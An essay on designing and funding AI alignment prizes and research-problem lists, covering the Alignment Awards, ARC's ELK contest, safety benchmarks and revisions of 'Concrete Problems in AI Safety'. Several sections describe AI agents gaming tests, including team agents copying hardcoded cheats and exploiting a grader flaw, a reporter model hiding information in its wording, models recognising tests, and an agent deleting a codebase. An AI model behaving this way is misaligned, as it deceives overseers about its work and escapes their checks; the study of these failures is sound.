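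The Lean community certified Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, but the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, explains that the prize rules concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". Even if a journal published the proof in December 2026, the institute could not pay before December 2028. Lifland and colleagues expect AI systems to have taken over AI research by then, so an alignment prize with the same rules, meant to encourage solutions before that happens, might not be paid until afterwards.

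The procedure also depends on mathematicians eventually agreeing. Those who check a proof independently usually reach the same verdict, and the institute can wait for it. When they disagree, as with Mochizuki's papers on the abc conjecture, a prize-giver can withhold the money without endangering anyone.

Alignment researchers sometimes disagree about whether a problem is still open. In 2022 the organisers of a contest chose corrigibility, the problem of building AI systems that accept correction and shutdown, as one of the most important in the field. A researcher who had written several papers on it replied that the technical problem was mostly solved, and that the big open question was how to make developers use the solutions. Waiting two years would not lead to general acceptance of either view. A funder who required general acceptance before awarding a prize would probably never pay,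 or would pay for whatever was popular.

### The AI Alignment Awards

That contest was the AI Alignment Awards, which offered up to $100,000 and was funded by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It set two problems. For the first, entrants had to suggest ways to prevent or detect goal misgeneralisation, which occurs when an AI system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The second, the shutdown problem, is how to make sure people can switch off powerful AI systems that might resist. Entries were essays of about 500 words, and a more rigorous definition of the shutdown problem could win. A main aim was to find promising newcomers.

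The senior judges were Richard Ngo of OpenAI; Lauro Langosco, a doctoral student at Cambridge; Nate Soares, who ran a research organisation; and John Wentworth. The two problems came from papers on which Soares and Langosco were the lead authors. An early version of the rules, which the organisers later replaced, gave half the marks for explaining how a proposal addressed a core problem or otherwise advanced the field, a quarter for understanding the problem, and a quarter for explaining the proposal's limitations. An entrant could therefore have scored well with an idea that did not work.

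One commenter complained that the four judges seemed to have only one lead-author paper between them at the top machine-learning conferences. Sam Bowman agreed, and expected the large sums, subjective criteria and panel from a small community to look "pretty fishy" to established researchers, even if the judging was fair. He thought the Inverse Scaling Prize, another contest he was helping with, reduced these problems by using partly numerical criteria, a larger panel and outside reviewers.

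The organisers replied that the judges were among the few people who had thought hard about these problems. They said they would have preferred precise criteria and a more diverse panel, but many core alignment problems were not yet defined well enough for precise grading. This reply defends the criteria reasonably well but the panel less well, because vague criteria make it more important that outsiders trust the judges.

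In July 2023, the AI Alignment Awards announced seven winners, chosen by the judges from 118 entries. The prizes ranged from $5,000 to $16,000 and totaled $61,000. Wentworth wrote that one entry, which won $11,000, wasn't "particularly promising" as a proposal but showed an unusually strong grasp of the problem.

Another $11,000 winner, by Maximilian Snyder, was a proof that anyone could check. It concerns an agent that should pursue some goal without caring whether people shut it down. Snyder considered two reasonable conditions:

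- If two actions give the same chance of shutdown, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected value.
- If one action is better than another both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, the agent prefers that action, whatever the two actions do to the chance of shutdown.

Four actions with invented values show why no agent can always meet both:

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Value if shut down | Value if not | Expected value |
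|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

The first condition implies that the agent prefers A to B and C to D, and the second implies that it prefers B to C and D to A. These preferences form a cycle, so the agent can't choose consistently. Any solution to the shutdown problem therefore has to give up one of the conditions, though Snyder's result doesn't rule out a solution.

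The contest's largest award, $16,000, went to Elliott Thornley, who proved theorems about the shutdown problem and proposed a training method that might get around them. A competent outsider could check the theorems, but judging whether the training method was promising took expertise. The contest paid for both kinds of work from the same prize pool.

### Paying for ideas that survive attack

Earlier in 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest on a narrower problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The problem is how to make an AI model answer straightforward questions honestly when it knows the answer.

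Suppose a camera is monitoring a diamond, and a thief takes the diamond and hacks the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. One model, the predictor, has learned enough about the world to represent the theft in its internal state. Another, the reporter, reads that state and answers people's questions. ARC's researchers want the reporter to translate the predictor's internal information into answers. They fear training will instead produce a reporter that predicts what a person watching the camera would believe and gives that as its answer.

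Entrants proposed training methods, and researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tried to describe a situation in which each method would fail. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* compares this to one "move and counter-move" in a game. According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a method earned at least $5,000 if it survived every counterexample already on the list, even if the researchers could break it with a new one. Once ARC had posted a counterexample, later entries had to survive it too. A method could earn $50,000 if the researchers had not considered it before and it either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. Entrants could also win prizes for new counterexamples or for clarifying the problem.

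One group of entries proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers helped another AI system do a task, since true answers ought to be useful. But the reporter could earn the reward without answering truthfully, by hiding useful information in its choice of words. ARC's researchers thought this would almost always be possible, so entries vulnerable to it received only an honourable mention.

Other entrants blocked the trick by removing information from the wording and requiring the answers to be consistent. The trick would then work only if the reporter encoded its message in claims that people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The researchers considered this a substantial extra assumption, so these entries won prizes.

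The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, from 197 proposals. The awards totalled $274,000, and nobody won the $50,000 prize. The researchers acknowledged "many fuzzy judgment calls", such as when it was unclear whether a counterexample was new, and slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

A losing entrant could see a specific reason for the decision and try to answer it. But a proposal may survive only because the attackers missed a flaw. This way of judging can also penalise useful work, because ARC wanted methods that hold in the worst case and acknowledged that its difficult cases might never come up in practice.

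### Prizes of ten million dollars or more

Larger prizes might attract people from outside the field. In autumn 2022, a researcher at the research organisation Rethink Priorities spent about 16 hours on the idea and estimated that it would cost between $10 million and $2 billion. The upper part of that range came from Holden Karnofsky's earlier suggestion of a prize of around $1 billion.

The researcher thought the main obstacle was the lack of a question worth that much. A good question would be open to outsiders, and a solver could clearly show that they had solved it. Nearly all alignment researchers should accept it, the people it was meant to attract should like it, and a sceptic should have tried to find fault with it. Entrants would also need a better standard than "these five alignment researchers think your proposal will work". The researcher therefore favoured engineering tasks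 over a huge prize for theory.

The study also estimated the cost per hour of the work a prize might attract. It took another group's guess of a million hours for P versus NP and multiplied it by seven, giving about 7 million hours over 20 years for the seven Clay prizes. If a well-run $100 million alignment prize attracted a fortieth as much work, or 175,000 hours, it would cost about $570 an hour.

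This is a very rough guide. The researcher later doubted the comparison because the Clay problems already have great prestige among mathematicians. An earlier AI Alignment Prize, which ran from 2017 to 2019, received 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries in successive rounds, and LessWrong lists lack of prestige as one reason for its limited impact. The hourly figure also assumes that someone wins. If nobody does, the funder keeps the money but may damage the field's reputation.

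Prize money now matters less to the best-equipped solvers. Daily Baltic reports an estimate that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work cost at least $10 million in computing and electricity. That is ten times the Clay prize, which the company said it would not seek. A funder who wants outsiders to compete could do more by paying for their computing than by raising the prize.

### What a funder can pay for

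A funder can also pay for high scores on a benchmark. ARC Prize, which is unrelated to the Alignment Research Center, is a contest of about $1 million built around a benchmark of abstract puzzles. It measures capability rather than safety, but its organisers face the same problem of entrants who learn the test instead of the skill. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes one defence, which is to have people write all the puzzles and give each puzzle a different rule. The contest has also given separate awards for papers, which can reward a good idea that doesn't get the top score.

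| The funder pays for | How this can fail | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| A proof | The statement misses what people cared about | Specialists are disappointed, but the solver has met the terms |
| A benchmark score | A method raises the score without improving the property behind it | The method does badly on a held-out test or audit, if the funder has arranged one |
| Surviving attack | The attackers miss a flaw, or reject a useful method because of a far-fetched case | Someone finds the flaw later, perhaps after deployment; a wrongly rejected method may go unnoticed |
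| A panel's judgement | The judges share a mistake or a preference | Outsiders dispute the awards or stay away; a mistake that everyone shares may not show at all |

Paying in stages can protect against some of these failures. Suppose a funder offers $1 million for a way to detect hidden objectives in AI models. The entrant could receive $200,000 for finding objectives that another team has planted in models the entrant has never seen. The entrant could receive another $300,000 if paid attackers try for six months to train a model that escapes detection and fail. The last $500,000 would be paid if the method still works on more capable models a year later. If it stops working, the funder saves half the money and learns how long the method lasted.

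### When one company sets, solves and grades the problem

Contest organisers usually deal with conflicts of interest by barring insiders from winning. Serving members of the Clay institute's board and scientific advisory board can't receive its prizes. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that Karnofsky would have received $15,000 if he had not been on the center's board. The AI Alignment Awards paid only three of the four members of one winning team, because the fourth, Ethan Perez, had advised the project. The Center for AI Safety's *Competition Terms* bar staff of the sponsor, Scale AI, from winning, but organisers from Scale AI help judge the entries.

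These rules stop judges from paying themselves or their colleagues. They don't help when a judge cares about the answer for another reason, as an AI company does when it judges whether its own model is safe enough to release.

In the two studies of automated alignment research, Anthropic and its fellowship programme chose the problems, Anthropic's models did the work, and the researchers graded it. The researchers reported results that made the agents look worse, such as the failed trial on a production model and the cheating, but readers had to rely on them to do so. The Riemann proof also came from an Anthropic employee using Anthropic's model, but the company did not pose the problem, and people outside the company checked the answer.

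An alignment list can separate these roles by naming one organisation to choose the tests and another to run them. Outside graders will often need access to a company's models. They should agree beforehand on that access and on the right to publish an unfavourable result. METR did not have that right when it reviewed Anthropic's Risk Report in October.

### Whether to publish the questions at all

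A solution to an alignment problem, or even a clear statement of it, might help someone build dangerous AI sooner. As soon as Muehlhauser posted *Open Problems*, a reader asked whether he intended to publish the questions whose answers would let someone build a Friendly AI. The reader added that the Manhattan Project "would never have published a list of questions" that would let someone build a nuclear bomb.

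Muehlhauser replied that he planned to publish problem definitions that reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster, and hoped not to publish any that increase it. The reader found this defensive and explained that some seemingly harmless advances in Friendly AI research might be dangerous. Muehlhauser answered that he had nothing more substantive to offer yet. He did not explain how he would tell which problem definitions reduce the risk and which increase it.

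The comparison with the bomb is a poor argument for keeping a whole list secret. The Manhattan Project's secrecy was meant to stop enemies from building the same weapon, but a safety method is most useful if every developer has it, including careless ones. Secrecy makes more sense for some individual entries. Developers could use a weak-to-strong method that worked across many subjects to train more capable models wherever they lack reliable labels. A proof of ARC's conjecture about circuits would be much less useful to them.

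An author can therefore ask what a developer with no interest in safety would do with a solution. If the developer would eagerly use it, publishing the problem carries more risk. The developer would also have a reason to fund the research, so a safety funder's money may do more good elsewhere. A researcher at Rethink Priorities had a related worry, that very large prizes might draw skilled people into AI who then work on making it more capable, but had no solution to suggest.

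### Safety scores that track capability

A benchmark can also reward capability by accident. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with measures of general knowledge and reasoning across dozens of models. Many safety scores were highly correlated with general capability and with the computing power used in training. This could let developers present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to.

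If the correlation between a safety score and capability is 0.9, differences in capability statistically account for 0.9², or 81%, of the variance in the safety score. A prize for the highest score would then usually go to whoever had the most capable model.

Later studies have found a less consistent pattern. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on long computer tasks, stronger models were generally safer. But the score excludes runs where the agent failed to carry out the task, and capability alone did not make the agents reliably safe. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes early evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or more prone to misbehave on their own. Of the 40 behavioural benchmarks it covers, 24 measure only safety, so they may reward agents for refusing harmless tasks.

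*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that models with similar general ability often differed in safety, depending on which company had made them. Among models from the same company, the correlations were sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and averaged close to zero. They also depended heavily on the choice of models. One was −0.45 among the first 21 models and +0.07 among 19 added later. An author therefore can't tell whether a benchmark has the problem without checking it on current models.

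A low correlation isn't enough, because random scores would have one too. The benchmark should also distinguish a model that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave from an otherwise similar model without that training.

The simplest protection is to give every entrant the same starting model and pay for the improvement, as long as the model doesn't become less useful. Chen and colleagues measured their agents' methods in roughly this way. If entrants bring their own models, the funder can compare each score with the typical score for models of similar capability. Suppose models with a general score of 70 usually get 80 on the safety benchmark, and models with a general score of 75 usually get 84. If a model from the first group gets 82 and one from the second gets 84, the first should win the prize, because it is two points above its group's typical score and the other is only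 level with its own.

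## Revising the list as AI systems change

A theorem stays proved, but a method that stops an AI model from lying may work only on that model and perhaps a few others like it. Developers replace their models several times a year, so the maintainers of an alignment list have to keep checking whether old results still apply and whether the old wording still describes the problem. The best-known alignment list is now ten years old, long enough to judge how well it has lasted.

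### Five problems and a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) covers accidents, defined as cases where designers have one goal in mind but the system they deploy does something harmful and unexpected. It names five problems and illustrates each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

| Problem | What goes wrong | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective covers one task and ignores everything else | Knock over a vase because that is the faster way to clean |
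| Reward hacking | The objective has an easy solution that defeats its purpose | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | People can judge the behaviour, but it costs too much to ask them often | Throw away a stray phone as if it were a sweet wrapper |
| Safe exploration | The system does harm by trying things out | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training | Use its office methods on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

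Amodei and colleagues chose problems that researchers could start experimenting on at once. They avoided scenarios about superintelligence because they thought these encouraged imprecise speculation. They also expected the five problems to become more important as developers used reinforcement learning more, gave agents more autonomy and put them in more complex environments, all of which developers have since done.

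### What became of the five

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, whose writing Casper and Mindermann led, is a good place to look for the five problems today. Reward hacking has changed least. Its name and basic meaning are the same, but the examples are now real cases instead of the hypothetical robot. In one case, a model wrote "let's hack" while looking for code that would pass its tests without solving the problem.

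The meaning of "scalable oversight" has changed since 2016. The example then was an office robot deciding whether to throw away a phone. Anyone in the office could have told it the answer, but it couldn't ask every time. Now the difficulty is that people may be unable to judge a stronger system's work at all. A method that let the robot ask 99% fewer questions would have been excellent progress on the 2016 problem, but it would do little for the 2026 problem if nobody could answer the remaining questions. Casper and Mindermann also warn that developers could use better oversight methods to build systems that people can't reliably monitor, a risk that doesn't arise in the robot example.

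Amodei and colleagues listed side effects as a separate problem in 2016, but a later list mentions them only in a phrase, in a section on specifying what a system should do. Amodei and colleagues hoped for a general solution, such as penalizing a system for changing its environment. For example, a robot working in a room would lose points in proportion to the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the room's current state, sᵢ, and its starting state, s₀.

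Suppose a robot earns 10 points for moving a box and loses 2 points if it walks around a vase on the way. Without a penalty for breaking the vase, it does better by breaking it, scoring 10 instead of 8. A penalty of 3 lowers the 10 to 7, so the robot walks around. But the robot also loses points for changes that other people make, so if someone leaves a cup on a desk, it gains by taking the cup away.

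Designers could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. That solves the problem of the cup, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot holding a heavy box. The result also depends on how the designers describe the room, because a spinning fan may count as never changing under one description and as changing all the time under another.

Today's agents cause more serious accidents than broken vases. In July 2025, one deleted a software company's entire codebase. For such cases, Casper and Mindermann recommend research on sandboxing, which means restricting what an agent can access. Sandboxing is a more modest goal than a general penalty, but it doesn't require anyone to define harm in advance.

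The other two problems, safe exploration and unfamiliar conditions, are no longer headings. Part of the concern about safe exploration now comes under sandboxing and gradual release, which starts with small, controlled tests as drug trials do. Work on unfamiliar conditions has moved towards deliberate attacks. Entrants in one competition found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems. The original worry has also partly reversed. In 2016 it was that a robot might not notice it had been moved from an office to a factory, but evaluation awareness is a problem because models can tell when they are no longer being tested.

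"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) leaves out much of what now worries researchers. It excludes deliberate misuse because it is about accidents. There was less reason to leave out accidents among groups of AI agents, but all five of its robot examples involve a single machine.

### When a team of agents learns to cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied such groups in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, which every correct program failed. If a test expected 2 + 2 to equal 5, for example, a cheating agent could write a program that added correctly except when both inputs were 2. The instructions forbade this and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete.

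When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a file of earlier submissions, which an automatic check had labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Seeing the cheat explains only part of the difference. The team instructions also stated that code passing the visible tests was accepted, and that statement alone led 30 of 68 agents without teammates to cheat. Seeing a cheat still had a large effect. In an experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the file, the same model cheated 44% of the time with none and 96% of the time with one.

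Catching the cheat did not reliably prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file, nearly always marked as rejected, cheated anyway, since they had still learned a method that passed the test.

The cheating did not always carry over to a new agent or a new problem. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second problem.

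The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A note that the test was faulty reduced cheating from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so even the ranking of developers may change with the model or the setting.

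In most of these experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat. Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which cheating arose unprompted. A hundred agents working together on 71 open problems had correctly solved 37 in about an hour when one found a flaw in the automatic grader. The method for exploiting it spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

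The spread is harder to measure outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses an incident in which OpenAI agents used exploits that other agents had suggested on a message board. The agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have encouraged them without being the original cause. Anthropic has begun to study how agents interact but is still very uncertain about what happens at scale.

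The 2016 definition of reward hacking covers all this cheating, since the agents found an easy solution that defeated the purpose of the test. But a researcher who followed the 2016 examples would have tested one agent at a time. That researcher would have recorded a 7% cheating rate for GPT-5.6 Luna and might have moved on to another problem.

### Drivers, managers and doctors

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) criticises the 2016 list for a different omission. Raji and Dobbe compared three of the list's definitions with real failures, all from 2020 or earlier, and found that the definitions left out much of what had gone wrong.

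Their example for safe exploration is the self-driving Uber car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 during a test drive. The software failed to identify her as a pedestrian. Uber had expected its software to make mistakes and had put a human operator in the car, but the operator was looking at a phone. Managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did. US accident investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the driver could have overridden the autopilot at any time but had come to rely on it too much.

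Raji and Dobbe illustrate scalable oversight with a cancer-treatment advice system that IBM built for a hospital in Houston at a cost of $62 million. Privacy laws prevented IBM from getting patient records, so it trained the system on medical guidelines and journal articles instead. When regulators approved an important new drug based on evidence from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases weren't enough to change the system's advice. The hospital's programme ended before any doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on patients.

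These cases are a good reason not to retire an entry as soon as a technical fix exists. Uber had a way to monitor its operators and Tesla had a way to override the autopilot, but people still died. An entry on oversight should therefore cover whether people use the method under ordinary working conditions.

Raji and Dobbe's example for side effects is less convincing. Netflix released customers' viewing data for a contest to improve its recommendations, and customers sued over privacy. Releasing the data was the company's choice, not an unexpected act by an AI system. Amodei and colleagues had supported work on privacy but left it to other researchers. A list that covered every harm connected with AI would be too broad to guide anyone's work.

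### Two editions of one list

The Singapore Consensus allows a closer comparison, because two editions appeared about a year apart. A planning committee of eight drafted the first edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), and revised it with more than 100 people from 11 countries, who met in April 2025. All eight also served on the 14-member steering committee for the 2026 edition. Casper and Mindermann helped write both editions, and Oskar Galeev joined them as a lead writer for the second. Because so many of the same people worked on both, most of the changes probably reflect what happened in AI rather than a change of authors.

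The first edition had three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. Societal resilience, which means preparing society for AI failures and misuse, had only one paragraph, at the end. In the second edition it became a fourth area. Casper and Mindermann explain that a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

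They name three sets of research priorities as critical after the past year's developments:

- **Misuse.** Cyberattacks and sexual deepfakes had increased sharply, and several developers could no longer rule out a high risk that their models would help someone make biological weapons.
- **Open-weight models.** Anyone can download these models and remove their safeguards, and they were only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.
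- **Models that undermine oversight.** Some could recognise tests, and developers were increasingly using AI systems to supervise other AI systems.

A companion report covers AI agents, which companies had begun to deploy widely.

Each edition has 13 numbered sections below the level of the areas:

| What happened | Number | Sections |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the same title | 7 | Secure evaluation infrastructure; system safety assessment; loss-of-control risk assessment; specification and validation; design and implementation; verification; AI ecosystem monitoring |
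| Reworded | 4 | Audits and benchmarks; downstream impacts; system monitoring; societal resilience |
| No longer separate | 2 | Metrology (the science of measurement); dangerous capabilities, now part of system evaluations |
| Newly separate | 2 | Controlling highly capable systems; infrastructure and institutions for AI agents |

The entries within these sections changed more. The design section gained entries on open-weight models, AI agents and interaction between agents. It lost its entry on model editing (making precise changes to a trained model), although the 2026 introduction to that area still gives it as an example. Coverage of guaranteed safety by design shrank to part of a paragraph elsewhere. Four other headings disappeared from the main report: corrigibility, containment, off-switches, and "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately make misbehave to test safety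 methods).

Casper and Mindermann give reasons for the additions but not for the removals. Some topics had only moved. For instance, sandboxing covers part of containment, and the companion report has a section on interrupting agents. But in 2025 Song and colleagues called metrology an important open area and noted that too few people worked on model organisms. These headings were gone a year later, and readers can't tell whether researchers made progress, lost interest or ran out of space.

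Neither edition marks any problem as solved. Perhaps the closest to solved is detecting and filtering child sexual abuse material, where Casper and Mindermann consider the science fairly mature and adoption the main obstacle. They also think developers could probably have prevented some recent incidents with existing methods, which supports Raji and Dobbe's point. Both editions call disagreement among people about how AI systems should behave "fundamentally unsolvable". It stays on the list because people have acceptable ways of handling disagreement, such as voting.

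### Whether only the examples change

Someone could fairly object that these are changes of detail. Researchers still want to know, as they did in 2016, how to specify what a system should do, how to oversee it, and how to make its good behaviour generalise to new situations. Seven of the 13 section titles in the Singapore Consensus did not change in a year when AI changed a great deal. On this view, a list's author should state the lasting questions and let researchers supply the current examples, much as mathematicians kept working on Hilbert's problems by reinterpreting them.

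This is right about the headings. Specification, oversight and generalisation are still a good way to organise much of the field, and renaming them every year would make progress harder to follow. But these headings last partly because they are so general that no result could settle them.

A stricter criterion is whether a complete solution to the old entry would also solve the new one. For scalable oversight it would not, because a robot that rarely needs to ask for help still depends on people who know the answer. For reward hacking, the answer depends on the solution. A test with no faults would stop both the lone agent and the team from reward hacking, but training that makes a lone agent honest might fail when the agent joins a team.

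The three questions also leave out misuse. An open-weight model that does exactly what a criminal asks has followed its instructions and may have generalised perfectly. The objection therefore supports a two-level list, where the broad headings stay the same and the specific entries below them have dates.

### How to keep an entry up to date

The Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the web page for the first edition, calls it "a living document" and invites comments. That is a good start, but readers also need to see what changed and why. An author can make this possible by adding four things to each entry:

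1. The date of writing and the date of the next review.
2. The kind of AI system the entry is about, and what the author takes for granted about it and the people using it.
3. The results or events that would retire the entry.
4. Partial results, each with the models and conditions in which researchers obtained it.

The second item would have helped in 2016. If the entry on scalable oversight had included the words "people can judge any single action correctly when asked", readers could have seen that the entry needed rewriting once models began to produce work that people couldn't judge.

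Retired entries should stay visible, with the reason they were retired and a link to any replacement. A funder should respond very differently to entries marked "solved", "out of date", "merged with another entry" and "method known but not in use".

An entry based on Vaid's experiments could look like this. The 5% limit and the number of model generations are only examples, and an author would need to discuss them with developers and outside testers.

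| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Problem | AI agents copy a teammate's cheat after an automatic check has accepted it |
| Dates | Written 5 December 2026; next review June 2027 |
| Systems | Language-model agents that see each other's graded work and whose weights do not change while they work |
| Question | Can developers keep cheating below 5% among agents that have seen an accepted cheat, without reducing the number of ordinary tasks the agents complete? |
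| Retire as solved if | Outside testers find rates below 5% on secret tasks of several kinds, for three successive generations of models from at least three developers, in the conditions in which companies use them |
| Retire as out of date if | Agents stop seeing each other's work, or begin to learn permanently from it; the second case needs a new entry |
| Partial results | **Claude Opus 5.5:** no cheating in 84 cases. **GPT-5.6 Luna:** a teammate's warning cut cheating from 54 to 18 of 84 agents when the cheat had no label, but 82% still cheated after a warning when the check had accepted it. **GPT-4.1:** a note admitting that the test was faulty cut cheating from 86% to 44% |
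| Not yet tested | Removing rejected cheats from the shared file; tasks other than programming |

The result for Claude Opus 5.5 isn't enough to retire the entry, though it looks like a solution. If the 84 cases were independent, finding no cheating in them would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%. That is below the limit, but the result covers only one model on one kind of task. At the June review, the maintainer would first need to find out whether anyone had repeated the test on that model's successor.
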